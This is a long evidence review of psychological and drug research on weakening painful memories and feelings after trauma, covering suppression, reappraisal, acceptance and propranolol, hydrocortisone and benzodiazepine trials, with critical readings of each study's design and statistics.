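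Sevenster's experiment was a real test of the surprise condition, because its result could have contradicted the theory. But negative results are hard to interpret. As Stemerding and colleagues point out, nobody can observe directly whether a person's memory has become unstable, so researchers infer it from whether the drug worked. They can then fit any result to the theory by concluding that the surprise was the right size if the fear goes, and too small or too large if it stays.

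Shock ratings can partly show whether a person was surprised, because someone who was surprised should expect fewer shocks afterwards. In Stemerding's two-picture group, the average rating didn't fall, which suggests that the group wasn't surprised. But 13 of the 31 people did lower their ratings, and they benefited no more than the rest. Luyten's results in rats are also hard for the theory to explain. Every tone in training had come with a shock, so a tone without one should have surprised the rats.

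The condition would be a proper part of the theory if researchers said beforehand how much surprise a given memory needs, and accepted the result when the prediction failed. At the moment, when someone brings it up after a failed experiment, it is mostly a rescue. It is also hard to use. No one knows how much surprise would unsettle a ten-year-old memory of a car crash, and simply announcing one doesn't seem to be enough: Marinos and colleagues told some volunteers that they were about to learn something new about the pictures, and their fear came back anyway on a measure of sweating. (Trials of propranolol in patients, and of visual tasks for intrusive memories, can show whether those treatments help even if this theory of how they work is wrong.)

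### White bears

Suppression needs no drug, but psychologists have advised against it for decades, mainly because of Daniel Wegner's white-bear research. Volunteers spent five minutes saying whatever came into their heads while trying not to think of a white bear. They rang a bell whenever they thought of one, which happened repeatedly. When Wegner then told them to think of the bear, they thought of it more often than people who had been free to think of it from the start, a result known as the rebound effect.

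Wegner proposed that suppression takes two mental processes, a search for something else to think about and a check for whether the bear has come back, which requires keeping the bear in mind to some extent. When a person is tired or busy, the search falters but the checking continues.

The rebound seems to be smaller than commonly believed. Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, report that meta-analyses find a small rebound just after people stop suppressing, and that it disappears after a correction for small-study bias, the tendency of small studies to be published only when they find an effect. Mamat and Anderson advocate suppression, so their summary isn't neutral. Pressure not to think of something may also be part of why suppression fails, since the experiments in *Taming the white bear* suggest that people suppress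 a thought more successfully when they feel permitted to have it.

### The think/no-think task

In ordinary life, something such as a junction or a song usually triggers a memory, but in the white-bear experiment the only reminder of the bear is the instruction itself. The think/no-think task imitates everyday reminders. People learn pairs of words until the first word brings the second to mind. They then see some of the first words again, with a signal either to think of the second word or to keep looking at the first and stop the second from coming to mind. Finally, the researchers test their memory for all the pairs, including some left out of the middle stage.

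Those untouched pairs are needed for comparison because people forget some words anyway. Healthy volunteers usually remember suppressed words less well than untouched ones, so suppression seems to add to ordinary forgetting, though the effect is typically modest.

Researchers have since studied memories that matter more to people. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, a review, describes an experiment in which people suppressed memories of their own immoral behaviour. The memories intruded less and felt less bad. That is encouraging for someone who torments herself over a trivial lapse, but it also suggests that people who have done something seriously wrong could ease their guilt without a drug.

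Counting intrusions is difficult because researchers have to ask people about them. *A mindful approach to controlling intrusive thoughts* raises the possibility that the question acts as a reminder. A chatbot that asked the woman every morning whether she was still thinking about the crash could have the same problem.

### Practising not thinking about a fear

Mamat and Anderson tested whether practising suppression harms people, as the rebound theory predicts, or helps them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they recruited 120 adults in 16 countries and trained them over video calls. Each person listed 20 fears about the next two years, 20 hopes and 36 neutral events, and chose a cue word for each. Someone afraid of a parent falling seriously ill might have chosen "ambulance".

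The researchers randomly assigned 61 people to suppress fears and 59 to suppress neutral events. A cue for an event appeared for four seconds, and the person had to recognise the event and then stop any thought or image of it. Participants did this 36 times for each event over three days. They also practised imagining other events, which were hopeful for half of them and neutral for the rest.

Suppression showed no sign of causing a rebound. Right after training, people recalled fewer details of the suppressed events than of similar events they hadn't suppressed, and they found the suppressed events less vivid and less upsetting. Only one person in 120 remembered more details than before. Six of the 61 people who suppressed fears found them more vivid afterwards, but five said the same of fears they hadn't suppressed.

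The people who had suppressed fears improved more on a combined measure of mental health than those who had suppressed neutral events, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Imagining happy events helped no more than imagining neutral ones. Three months later, the two suppression groups no longer differed on the combined measure, and the suppressed fears had faded no more than the others. Those who had suppressed fears were still less depressed than before training.

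Among people who suppressed fears, those who were more anxious at the start improved more, and this was still true at three months. The link was weak or absent in the neutral group, which suggests that it wasn't only because people with high scores have more room to improve and tend to drift back towards the average. Eleven people in the fear group had questionnaire scores that suggested PTSD. Three months later they were less depressed and less anxious, while 18 similar people in the neutral group hadn't improved significantly. Nine of the eleven said that learning to suppress had made them less anxious.

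Eleven people is very few, and a questionnaire about the pandemic is not a diagnosis. People who spent three days pushing away their worst fears may also have expected more from the training than people who pushed away thoughts of routine errands. The fears were about the future, and stopping yourself from imagining a possible illness could be quite different from stopping a memory of something that happened.

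The training was also very different from avoidance. Participants looked straight at a reminder of each fear dozens of times and nothing bad happened. This resembles extinction, and Mamat and Anderson think it may be part of why the training worked. The study gives some support to letting the woman drive through the junction and turn her mind away from the crash when she starts to remember it, but none to having a chatbot quietly keep the junction out of every conversation.

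### Survivors of the Paris attacks

A 2020 study by Mary and colleagues compared brain scans of survivors of the November 2015 Paris attacks who had PTSD, survivors who didn't, and people who hadn't been exposed to the attacks. During the scans, everyone did a version of the think/no-think task using neutral words and pictures. When an unwanted picture came to mind, survivors without PTSD showed a change in the connections between frontal control regions and memory regions such as the hippocampus, as though the control regions were suppressing the memory. This response was much weaker in survivors with PTSD. Mamat and colleagues cite the study as a sign that suppression may help people adapt after a trauma.

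Using neutral pictures is a strength, since it means the groups didn't differ merely because one was looking at something more upsetting. But nobody had scanned these people before the attacks, so good control over memory may have protected some survivors, or PTSD may have weakened the control of others, perhaps through months of bad sleep. The scans also measured how well people could suppress a memory when asked, not how often they tried to in daily life, and someone with PTSD may try all day and fail.

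In a follow-up published in 2025, researchers scanned survivors again about two years after the first scans. Those who had recovered from PTSD had regained much of the missing control, and they did so before their intrusive memories declined. This order makes it less likely that control recovered only because the symptoms had faded. It doesn't prove that better control caused the recovery, since therapy or a calmer life could have improved control first and symptoms later. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign survivors to practise suppression or an equally absorbing task, then count their intrusive memories months later.

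## Experiments and diary studies on turning feelings down

Laboratory studies of memory mostly test whether a fear has gone. To learn whether people do better without a painful feeling, psychologists have mainly studied reappraisal, which tends to make people feel less bad. Ford and Troy (2019) describe two drawbacks. People often try to reappraise and can't, and even when they succeed, feeling better doesn't always leave them better off. A reappraisal that lifts someone's mood but leaves them worse off is more troubling than a failed one, because it would look like a success on a mood rating.

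### When the problem can be fixed

In the weeks after the crash, the woman might have a sore neck that she can't make heal any faster and an insurer who is wrongly refusing her claim. Telling herself that things could be worse may help her cope with the sore neck. But if she tells herself the same thing about the claim, she may never make the phone call that would get it paid.

Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013) tested this idea on 170 people in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*. They measured skill at reappraisal by showing people sad film clips and asking them to think about what they were watching "in a more positive light" (Association for Psychological Science, *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*). They also measured how depressed people were, how severe their recent stress had been, and how far they could control it. Among people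 with uncontrollable stress, such as a spouse's illness, those more skilled at reappraisal were less depressed, but among people with controllable stress, the more skilled were more depressed.

Troy's explanation is that people who are good at making themselves feel better put up with problems they could solve. But the researchers didn't assign people to be skilled or unskilled, so the second result could also arise if people who had been depressed for a long time had more practice at cheering themselves up. The journal later published a correction to the paper. In an earlier dissertation, Troy (2012) concluded that skill at reappraisal protected highly stressed people against long-term increases in depression, though this also depended on the kind of stress.

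Later work mostly supports the general idea. *Coping Flexibility* (Leslie-Miller, Joormann and Quinn, 2024) used daily diaries and found that depressed mood depended on how well people's coping matched the control they thought they had. *Strategy‐Situation Fit of Proactive Emotion Regulation and the Role of Personality* cites two other studies that found Troy's pattern in daily life, but describes the evidence on matching a strategy to the strength of the feeling as mixed. *Change the things you can* (Troy, Ford and colleagues, 2017) suggests that reappraisal skill may be especially useful to people of lower socioeconomic status. That would make sense if they have less power to change what upsets them.

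Troy's result suggests saving reappraisal for problems people can't fix, but people don't seem to do this reliably. In *Moment-to-Moment Interplay Among Stress Appraisals and Emotion Regulation Flexibility in Daily Life*, people reappraised more when they felt in control of a stressor, provided the stress was mild. Under severe stress, feeling in control made no difference to how much they reappraised. Reappraising a small, fixable annoyance probably does little harm. Still, before a friend or a chatbot offers the woman a brighter view of something, it would help to ask whether she can do anything about it.

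### Guilt at work

Kolber and the President's Council on Bioethics argued about whether wrongdoers should keep feeling guilty. In *Rethinking reappraisal*, Feinberg, Ford and Flynn (2020) studied how people behave when they reduce their guilt.

They began with a survey of 177 full-time employees who had felt guilt and shame at work in the past month. Those who used reappraisal more to control these feelings were more satisfied with their jobs and less burnt out. They also admitted to more misconduct, such as insulting colleagues or falsifying receipts. These correlations were all weak, between 0.16 and 0.24 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Reappraising anxiety or anger had no significant link with misconduct, which fits the idea that guilt in particular keeps people from misbehaving.

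The survey can't show whether reappraisal leads to misbehavior or follows from it, because people who misbehave have more guilt to explain away. The researchers therefore measured habitual reappraisal in 214 other employees and asked them a week later what bad thing they would do at work if a genie guaranteed that nobody would find out. Habitual reappraisers described worse acts and were more willing to carry them out. In a third study, business students who habitually reappraised guilt and shame behaved less ethically in a filmed negotiation, according to coders who didn't know the hypothesis.

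The last two studies were experiments. In one, 245 students each divided $15 three times with someone they believed was another participant. The researchers asked half of them to rethink the task in a way that reduced their guilt and told the others only to read the instructions carefully. The first group kept $10.01 on average and the second kept $8.81. This is a fairly blunt test, because telling people to feel less guilty about their offers more or less tells them that stingy offers are expected.

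The other experiment avoided that problem. About 300 people recruited online described something they felt guilty about. Half then reappraised it, while the rest practised accepting the guilt without trying to change it. Everyone then did a seemingly unrelated word puzzle, in which the fastest five would win $10, and reported their own time from an online stopwatch. The survey page also secretly timed them. Thirty-six percent of the reappraisal group claimed to be at least five seconds faster than they were, compared with 23% of the acceptance group.

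That gives a risk ratio of about 1.6, which is large for a few minutes' instruction. But the study had no group that did neither exercise, so we can't tell whether reappraisal made people cheat more or acceptance made them cheat less. The guilt people had reduced was also about an earlier episode, not the puzzle. Feinberg and his co-authors think the habit of explaining guilt away carried over to the puzzle, which is plausible, though they didn't measure guilt about cheating.

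This doesn't mean the woman should feel guilty about the crash. If it wasn't her fault, the guilt isn't useful. But if she was looking at her phone, someone who talks her out of feeling bad may also make her less likely to put the phone away next time.

### Feeling better about politics and doing less

Anger and worry can also push people to act, and researchers can study this in people whose side has lost an election. Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, studied 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters. Among 140 students surveyed in the weeks after her defeat, those who reappraised more had protested, donated and volunteered less. In a second sample, those who reappraised more planned to do less before the inauguration. When 145 of them reported in January what they had done, the link was weaker, and its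 statistical significance depended on the method of analysis.

The researchers later showed other Clinton voters news footage of Donald Trump and, in two experiments, randomly assigned some of them to reappraise it. Reappraisal reduced negative emotion, and people with less negative emotion intended to take less political action. Random assignment supports a causal claim only for the first finding, because people who were less upset might have had other reasons for intending to do less.

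Diaries come closer to ordinary life. In *The Political Is Personal*, Ford and colleagues had 198 Americans keep a diary for two weeks and another 811 for three. Each evening, participants wrote about the day's politics and their reactions to it. Political events regularly upset them, and this was generally associated with worse well-being and stronger motivation to act. People who successfully calmed themselves by reappraising events or distracting themselves felt better but were less motivated to act. Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar (2026), in *Political Is Personal*, surveyed 1,188 people five times around the 2024 election and found much the same trade-off, although the psychological benefits varied between racial groups.

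Whether this counts as harm depends on whose interests we consider. One person's protest rarely changes a policy, so someone who switches off the news and has a pleasant evening may have made a sensible choice for herself. Any harm is mostly to the cause, and it grows as more people do the same. A study that measures only how each person feels would not detect it.

In the three-week diary study, people who managed to accept their feelings about politics had better well-being and were no less politically active, according to the preprint summary that Nieman Lab quotes. If that holds up, the trade-off between well-being and political activity comes from trying to get rid of the feelings, and people can avoid it by accepting them.

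### Paracetamol and antidepressants

Drugs can dull feelings without giving a person a new way to think about a situation. The common painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen) may be one such drug. In 2016 Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way reported two experiments in which students took either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or a placebo. Those who took paracetamol felt less empathy for other people's pain, for example when reading about someone with a deep knife wound. Geoffrey Durso and colleagues had reported in 2015 that the drug made unpleasant pictures seem less unpleasant and pleasant ones less pleasant, so it may dull emotion in general.

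There are good reasons to doubt these findings. The first empathy experiment had 80 participants, 40 in each group. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect only if the standardised mean difference is at least about 0.63, and it would be surprising if one headache pill changed compassion by that much. When small studies do detect a smaller effect, they tend to overestimate it. Both papers also came from the same circle of researchers at Ohio State University. An unconnected laboratory would need to repeat the work with several hundred people before the results were a good reason to change what people take for headaches.

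The evidence on antidepressants is stronger, partly because patients complain of emotional blunting. They describe feeling flat, unable to cry at a funeral or enjoy good news. Guy Goodwin and colleagues surveyed 669 people taking antidepressants for depression and reported in 2017 that 46% had experienced some blunting. But people whose remaining depression was worse also reported more blunting. Depression can itself make people feel numb, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the numbness came from the drug.

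In 2023 Christelle Langley and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a common antidepressant to people who weren't depressed. For at least three weeks, 32 healthy volunteers took 20 milligrams a day of escitalopram, which acts on serotonin, and 34 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who was taking which. In a long series of tests afterwards, escitalopram had no significant effect on attention or memory, but it did affect how people learned from reward.

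In one test, people repeatedly chose between two options. One paid off more often than the other, though not every time, and after a while the two swapped. A standard way to model such choices is to suppose that people keep a running estimate of what each option is worth:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−sensitivity × (value of A − value of B)))

Suppose, for illustration, that someone has learned that A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.2. If her sensitivity is 5, she picks A about 95% of the time. If it is 2.5, she picks A about 82% of the time, even though she has learned the same values. The escitalopram group had lower sensitivity than the placebo group on this test and on a second one, which means that rewards influenced their choices less.

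Langley's team suggested that this may be what patients experience as blunting. That is a reasonable guess, but the tests measured the volunteers' choices, not whether they enjoyed things less. The drug can still be a good choice for someone with severe depression, who may gladly accept feeling a little flat. The finding matters more for a mildly unhappy person, who has less misery to relieve but about as much pleasure to lose.

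### Does sadness sharpen judgement?

Cheering sad people up may have a drawback if sadness helps them think clearly. The psychologist Joseph Forgas has argued for decades that a mildly bad mood signals that something is wrong and makes people attend more carefully to what is in front of them. His experiments suggest that sad people are harder to deceive, less easily misled by false details about something they witnessed, and less swayed by first impressions. Feinberg and colleagues also cite him for the claim that sadness makes people persevere.

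Forgas and his co-workers ran one study in a small Sydney shop, where they put toys and other trinkets by the till and tested shoppers' memory for them as they left. Shoppers remembered more on rainy days, when the researchers also played gloomy music, than on sunny ones. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign the weather, and people who shop in the rain may differ from those who shop in the sun. Much of Forgas's other evidence comes from small groups of students whose moods his team had influenced with a film or a memory.

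A related claim, known as "depressive realism", is that depressed people judge how much control they have more accurately than other people, who overestimate it. In a preregistered 2022 study of 380 people, Amelia Dev and colleagues found no relationship between depressive symptoms and either illusions of control or overconfidence. They studied symptoms of depression, not a passing low mood, so their result doesn't refute Forgas. It does show that a finding about sadness improving judgment can last for forty years and then fail in a more careful test. Forgas may be right that a slightly low mood makes some people more careful with some tasks, but that is a poor reason to leave anyone sad, particularly since people can get the same benefit by checking their work.

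### Why accepting a feeling can weaken it

In the cheating experiment, guilt barely changed among people who accepted it (from 4.44 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale), while it fell by more than a point among those who reappraised. Yet people who habitually accept their feelings seem to have fewer bad ones. *The Psychological Health Benefits of Accepting Negative Emotions and Thoughts* (Ford, Lam and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies of this, with 1,381 people altogether.

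In the first study, 1,003 students at Berkeley filled in questionnaires. The researchers measured acceptance by asking how often students judged their own feelings, with items such as "I tell myself I shouldn't be feeling the way that I'm feeling". Students who did this less were more satisfied with life and had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. The correlations with depression were between −0.43 and −0.49. They shrank but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for how much each student ruminated.

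Accepting situations had no such benefit. In one of the student samples, how far people said they accepted the reality of what had happened to them was unrelated to any measure of psychological health. The woman can therefore let herself be angry with the insurer without resigning herself to losing the claim.

One possible explanation is that accepting people just have easier lives, so in the second study the researchers gave everyone the same stress. In a laboratory, 156 women from the San Francisco area each had two minutes to prepare a three-minute speech about why they deserved a job. The researchers filmed the speeches, and the women knew that judges would later assess their body language. On a scale from 1 to 7, average negative emotion rose from 1.52 during a dull film to 2.63 during the speech. Women who had scored higher on acceptance a few days earlier tended to feel less negative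 emotion, but the correlation was only −0.20, so acceptance accounted for about 4% of the differences between them.

The third study followed 222 adults in Denver who had recently been through a stressful event. They completed the acceptance questionnaire and, about a week later, began a diary. Every night for two weeks, they picked the day's most stressful event and rated how strongly they had felt twelve negative emotions during it, including anger, guilt and loneliness. Six months later, they answered questions about their psychological health.

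People who scored one point higher on the five-point acceptance scale rated their negative emotions about a quarter of a point lower, also on a five-point scale. Six months later, they had better well-being and fewer symptoms, and their milder reactions to daily stress statistically accounted for much of the link between acceptance and these outcomes. Their positive emotions were no different, either in the diary or during the speech, so acceptance doesn't seem to dull positive emotions the way antidepressants sometimes do.

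Ford and colleagues explain the milder reactions by noting that people often make a feeling worse by fighting it. Suppose the woman's hands shake as she gets back into the car. If she tells herself that this is pathetic, she becomes ashamed as well as frightened, and she may spend the drive brooding about what is wrong with her. If she lets her hands shake, she feels only the fear, which will probably pass. She has only stopped adding to the fear, which is different from dampening it.

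Bailen, Koval and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Emotion and Nonacceptance of Emotion in Daily Life*, observed this over much shorter periods. They asked 187 women in the United States and Australia to report on their feelings 14 times a day for five days. When a woman did not accept what she was feeling, her negative emotion was stronger at the next report, even after accounting for how bad she had already felt. Strong negative emotion also led to less acceptance later on.

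That second direction is a problem for the Denver study. People who were already in good psychological health may have found their feelings easy to accept and then stayed healthy for six months. The researchers allowed for gender, ethnicity, social class and life stress, but they don't report allowing for how depressed or anxious people were at the start. The questionnaire may also partly measure depression itself, because depressed people tend to tell themselves off for their feelings. The researchers didn't teach anyone in the three studies to be more accepting, which is why they call for experiments. Ford's team cite a meta-analysis of existing experiments, in which people told to accept their feelings reduced negative emotion as much as people using other strategies, though the guilt in the cheating experiment shows that acceptance doesn't always work within minutes.

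### Listeners who validate and listeners who reframe

People seldom manage their feelings alone. Dore et al. (2017) distinguish between a listener validating someone's feelings ("That sounds terrifying, of course you're shaken") and offering them a different way to think about what happened ("You braked in time, and everyone walked away").

In 2012 Frédéric Nils and Bernard Rimé had people watch an upsetting film and then talk about it with a listener. They told some listeners to validate the speaker's feelings and others to encourage the speaker to see the film differently. Speakers whose feelings were validated felt closer to the listener and less alone, but they were no less distressed by the film. Those encouraged to see it differently were less distressed, although the conversation did less to bring them closer to the listener.

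This undermines the popular belief that talking about a painful experience is enough to make it hurt less. It also means that people's enjoyment of a conversation is a poor measure of whether it relieved their distress, and a chatbot that learned from such ratings would tend to learn to validate people's feelings. But feeling less alone is a real benefit, and for a lonely person it may matter more than a small drop in distress.

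A film is also easy to reframe, because its events happened to somebody else. The woman was in the car, and if her friend starts by saying that everyone walked away, she may conclude that the friend doesn't want to know how frightened she was. The same sentence might be welcome ten minutes later, once the friend has listened. We can't learn whether that order works better by comparing people who only validate with people who only reframe, and most good listeners probably do some of both.

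## Drug trials after trauma

Researchers have tested drugs on traumatic memories in two kinds of trials. In prevention trials, people take a drug within hours or days of a traumatic event, while the memory is still consolidating. In treatment trials, people who already have PTSD take a drug and recall a trauma that may be years old. Researchers hope the drug will disrupt the memory's reconsolidation.

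### Propranolol in the first hours

In the 2002 trial that set off the ethical dispute, Roger Pitman and colleagues enrolled 41 emergency-room patients, who took 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo within six hours of a trauma. The patients continued taking it four times a day for ten days, then tapered off over nine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6 of 20 placebo patients had PTSD a month later, compared with 1 of 10 propranolol patients (Pitman's team had excluded another propranolol patient as an outlier). At three months, two placebo patients (13%) and one propranolol patient (11%) had PTSD.

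Propranolol looked better on a physical measure. According to *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma*, a 2016 review, fewer of the patients who had taken it reacted strongly when they imagined the event. But only 24 of the 41 patients finished the trial. *Early pharmacological interventions for universal prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Bertolini, Robertson and colleagues, 2022) adds that Pitman's team worried that side effects had revealed who was taking the drug.

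Two later trials were less encouraging. In one, published in 2007, Murray Stein and colleagues screened 5,062 patients at a surgical trauma centre and enrolled 48. Seventeen took propranolol for two weeks, at up to 120 mg a day, and the rest took a placebo or gabapentin, a drug for seizures and nerve pain. Neither drug did significantly better than the placebo. Li and colleagues count the fall in symptoms in the propranolol group as evidence for the drug, but symptoms usually fall after an injury. Patients could start treatment as late as 48 hours after they were hurt, when most of the fast phase of memory consolidation is over.

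In 2012 Elizabeth Hoge and colleagues reported a trial with a higher dose, up to 240 mg a day. Their 41 patients started within 12 hours of the trauma and took the pills for 19 days. Overall, propranolol made no significant difference. Among patients who took their pills reliably, those on propranolol reacted less to a description of their trauma at five weeks, but the researchers decided to look at this subgroup only afterwards.

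Bertolini and colleagues pooled three propranolol trials, with 88 people in total, and found a risk ratio of 0.77 for having PTSD at three months (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.92). About 19 in 100 people have PTSD three months after a road crash. A risk ratio of 0.77 would mean about four fewer cases per 100 of them, but the confidence interval runs from 13 fewer to 17 more. A trial would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting four fewer. If it enrolled the same share of screened patients as Stein's trial, it would have to screen more than 200,000. We don't know whether early propranolol prevents PTSD, and the trials so far are too small to show whether it does.

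Li and colleagues found a more hopeful result, a risk ratio of 0.65 with an interval of 0.45 to 0.93. But the seven studies they combined include both prevention and treatment, and compare propranolol with a placebo, an antidepressant or nothing. In one study, the comparison group was people who had refused the drug. We can't use an average of such different studies to decide whether the woman in the car crash should take propranolol tonight.

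### Hydrocortisone and dexamethasone

Hydrocortisone is the medical name for cortisol, one of the hormones that strengthen a memory during a frightening event. *Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* explains that it might still help prevent PTSD because it also reduces the stress response and may make people retrieve a trauma memory less.

The early results were striking. Astill Wright and colleagues pooled five trials and found a risk ratio for PTSD of 0.32, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.74. The five trials had only 126 people between them, though, and about half of those were patients with septic shock (a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection) or patients having heart surgery. In a German trial published in 2001, 1 of 9 septic-shock patients who received hydrocortisone had PTSD about two and a half years later, compared with 7 of 11 who didn't. (The 2016 review prints the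 two percentages the wrong way round, but they fit the group sizes only in this order.)

This trial is weak evidence that hydrocortisone changes memories. The drug also treats the shock itself, so patients who receive it may simply have a less terrifying time in intensive care. The researchers hadn't originally planned to study PTSD, and some patients had died by the time they did. Patients on ventilators are also in a very different position from someone with a sore neck after a car crash.

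Trials with injured people are more relevant to her. In the largest of the five, 43 people took 20 mg of hydrocortisone or a placebo twice a day for ten days. In another, 17 people had a single injection within six hours. Cochrane's *Medicines to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder* summarises a 2024 review by Bertolini's team, which covered people who already had early symptoms. Across three hydrocortisone trials with 136 people, the risk ratio was 0.47, but the interval of 0.09 to 2.38 includes both benefit and harm. The trials also disagreed widely on symptom severity. *Early pharmacological interventions for prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Bertolini, 2024) records that one of them, a newer emergency-department trial, had enrolled 118 people. Hydrocortisone is the best candidate among the early drugs and may still help, but the evidence for giving it to someone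 after a car crash is weak.

Researchers are also trying the drug after difficult births. *Glucocorticoids after birth trauma* (Kountanis, Muzik and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study of whether mothers would accept the treatment and whether staff could deliver it. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone, so the study can't show whether the drug prevents PTSD.

The largest prevention trial, published in 2016, tested dexamethasone, a more powerful relative of hydrocortisone. Dutch heart-surgery patients received either 1 mg per kilogram of body weight or a placebo. Researchers asked them about PTSD between 18 months and four years later and found no clear benefit. Most of the people in Astill Wright's analysis of drugs other than hydrocortisone came from this trial. That analysis found a risk ratio of 0.75, with an interval (0.55 to 1.03) that just includes no effect. Bertolini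 and colleagues point out that dexamethasone doesn't easily pass from the blood into the brain, so we can infer little about hydrocortisone from this trial.

The two reviews disagree about the size of the dexamethasone trial. Astill Wright and colleagues list 2,458 patients, while Bertolini's team lists 1,244. The lower figure is far more plausible, because Astill Wright's review counts only 1,789 people in all 16 of its prevention trials. That review reports an overall risk ratio of 0.67 for early treatment, based on 2,821 people. The actual number of people is probably much lower, so the confidence interval is likely to be wider than reported.

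### Benzodiazepines

Benzodiazepines, sedatives such as Valium and Xanax, calm most people within about an hour. A doctor might well consider prescribing one to a woman who can't sleep after a crash.

There is no good evidence that benzodiazepines prevent PTSD, and some evidence that they make it more likely. In 2002 Thomas Mellman and colleagues gave 22 trauma patients either temazepam, a benzodiazepine sleeping pill, or a placebo for a week. Six weeks later, more of the temazepam group had PTSD, but with 11 people in each group the difference could easily be chance, and Cochrane notes that the trial collected no data at three months. In a 1996 study, people who had taken benzodiazepines after a trauma also did worse than similar people who hadn't. That study wasn't randomized, so the people who took the pills may have been worse off to begin with.

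In 2014, Barbara Rothbaum and colleagues reported a more worrying result from a trial of 156 veterans who already had PTSD. The veterans relived their worst memories using virtual reality, and some took a small dose of alprazolam (Xanax) before the sessions. Three months after treatment, 83% of the alprazolam group still had PTSD, compared with 48% of the placebo group. One explanation is that patients have to feel the fear to learn that it passes, and a sedative interferes with that learning. The trial tested sedation during therapy, not in the first nights after a crash, but it shows that a drug that calms people in the short term can leave them worse off later.

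### Propranolol with recall: one success and one failure

The best evidence that propranolol can treat PTSD comes from a Montreal trial of 60 adults with long-standing PTSD, described in *Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy* (Brunet, 2018). Once a week for six weeks, they took propranolol or a placebo, waited 90 minutes and recalled their trauma. In the first session, they wrote a present-tense account of its worst moments, including the physical sensations they had felt. In later sessions, they read it aloud to a therapist for 10 to 20 minutes.

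A week after treatment, the propranolol group scored 11.5 points lower than the placebo group on the Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale, an interview with a maximum score of 136, and 14.6 points lower on a questionnaire the patients filled out themselves. The benefit seemed to last. Psychiatric News' *Propranolol May Help PTSD Patients* (2018) gives average interview scores six months later of 52.0 for the propranolol group and 69.2 for the placebo group. But half of the 60 patients had dropped out or been excluded before finishing the six sessions, so the patients in the later averages may not be typical of those who started.

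*Traumatic memory reactivation with or without propranolol for PTSD* (Roullet, Vaiva and colleagues, 2021) tried to repeat this with 66 patients at three French hospitals. It used the same doses and recall procedure, but the readings took only 3 to 10 minutes. Only eight patients dropped out during treatment.

This time propranolol did no better than the placebo. On a questionnaire scored from 17 to 85, symptoms fell by 17.1 points in the propranolol group and 18.9 in the placebo group. About 61% of the propranolol group no longer had PTSD, and neither did about 66% of the placebo group. Before treatment, more than half of each group had been severely depressed, and afterwards only about a tenth were. (The paper's abstract says that PTSD symptoms fell by 39.28% with propranolol and 34.48% with placebo, which makes propranolol look slightly better. These figures match the shares of patients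 who still had PTSD, so the abstract seems to have mislabelled them.)

The groups still didn't differ significantly three months later. The average questionnaire score was 45.2 with propranolol and 41.5 with placebo, and 14% of the propranolol group and 24% of the placebo group had a PTSD diagnosis. The researchers warn that these low rates are partly misleading, because some patients had left the study for another treatment.

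Roullet and colleagues found one result in propranolol's favour when they split patients by initial severity. Among those with severe PTSD, 18 on propranolol and 15 on placebo, symptoms kept falling after treatment in the propranolol group but rose slightly in the placebo group. The difference between these changes was barely significant for PTSD (p = 0.048) and clearer for depression (p = 0.007). But the two groups' scores did not differ significantly at three months, and among the less severe patients the placebo group did slightly better. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. It is also hard to see why a drug that had weakened the memory during six sessions would show no advantage a week later but produce one after patients had stopped taking it.

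The two trials' results differ mainly in the placebo groups. On the patients' questionnaire, Brunet's placebo group improved by only 5 points, compared with almost 19 in France. Roullet's team suggests that the French patients benefited from facing the memory repeatedly and from kind staff, who comforted them when they cried or shook. That may be right, though Brunet's patients recalled their traumas too. The clinicians who interviewed his placebo group also found a good deal of improvement, 1.25 standard deviations, so they and the patients seem to have disagreed about how much better the patients were.

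Everyone in both trials recalled their trauma for a few minutes a week, so neither trial shows that doing this is an effective treatment. Some patients would have improved anyway, but the French patients had lived with their traumas for an average of six years, so it is less likely that so many would have recovered in six weeks without help. Most of them at least got through repeated recall without getting worse, and they didn't need propranolol to do so.

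Taïb, Birmes and colleagues (2025), in *Specific properties changes of traumatic memory in PTSD patients after multiple reactivations*, asked 46 patients 19 questions about how they experienced their trauma memory before and after six sessions. Patients whose PTSD improved found the memory less emotionally intense and felt less as though they were back in the past. Propranolol made no difference to any of the 19 answers, though we would expect it to if the drug specifically made memories less painful.

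*Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* (Steenen, Su and colleagues, 2022) reports another trial, in patients who were very afraid of having teeth removed. The researchers gave them propranolol or a placebo and asked them to recall the experience behind the fear. The drug slowed their hearts by about 20 beats a minute, so it was clearly active. A month later, fear had fallen slightly in both groups, and slightly more with the placebo. Only 36 people completed the trial, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

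### Why the pooled figures mislead

Astill Wright's review came too early to include Roullet's trial. For propranolol with recall, it reports a standardised mean difference of 0.32, with an interval of −0.93 to 1.56. Read literally, this means that patients did slightly worse with the treatment, but the figure combines two trials that tested different things. Everyone in Brunet's trial recalled the trauma and only some took propranolol, so it tested what the drug adds to recall. In the other trial, 18 veterans all took propranolol and only some recalled the trauma, in a single session, which tested what recall adds to the drug. The average of the two results doesn't measure either effect.

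The review's estimated effect for drugs and electroconvulsive therapy is −0.26, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.08, which could reflect a small benefit or none. The estimate is based on 215 people. One trial used sirolimus, which blocks protein production, but some patients recalled their trauma before the drug peaked in their blood. The trial of electroconvulsive therapy had eight patients.

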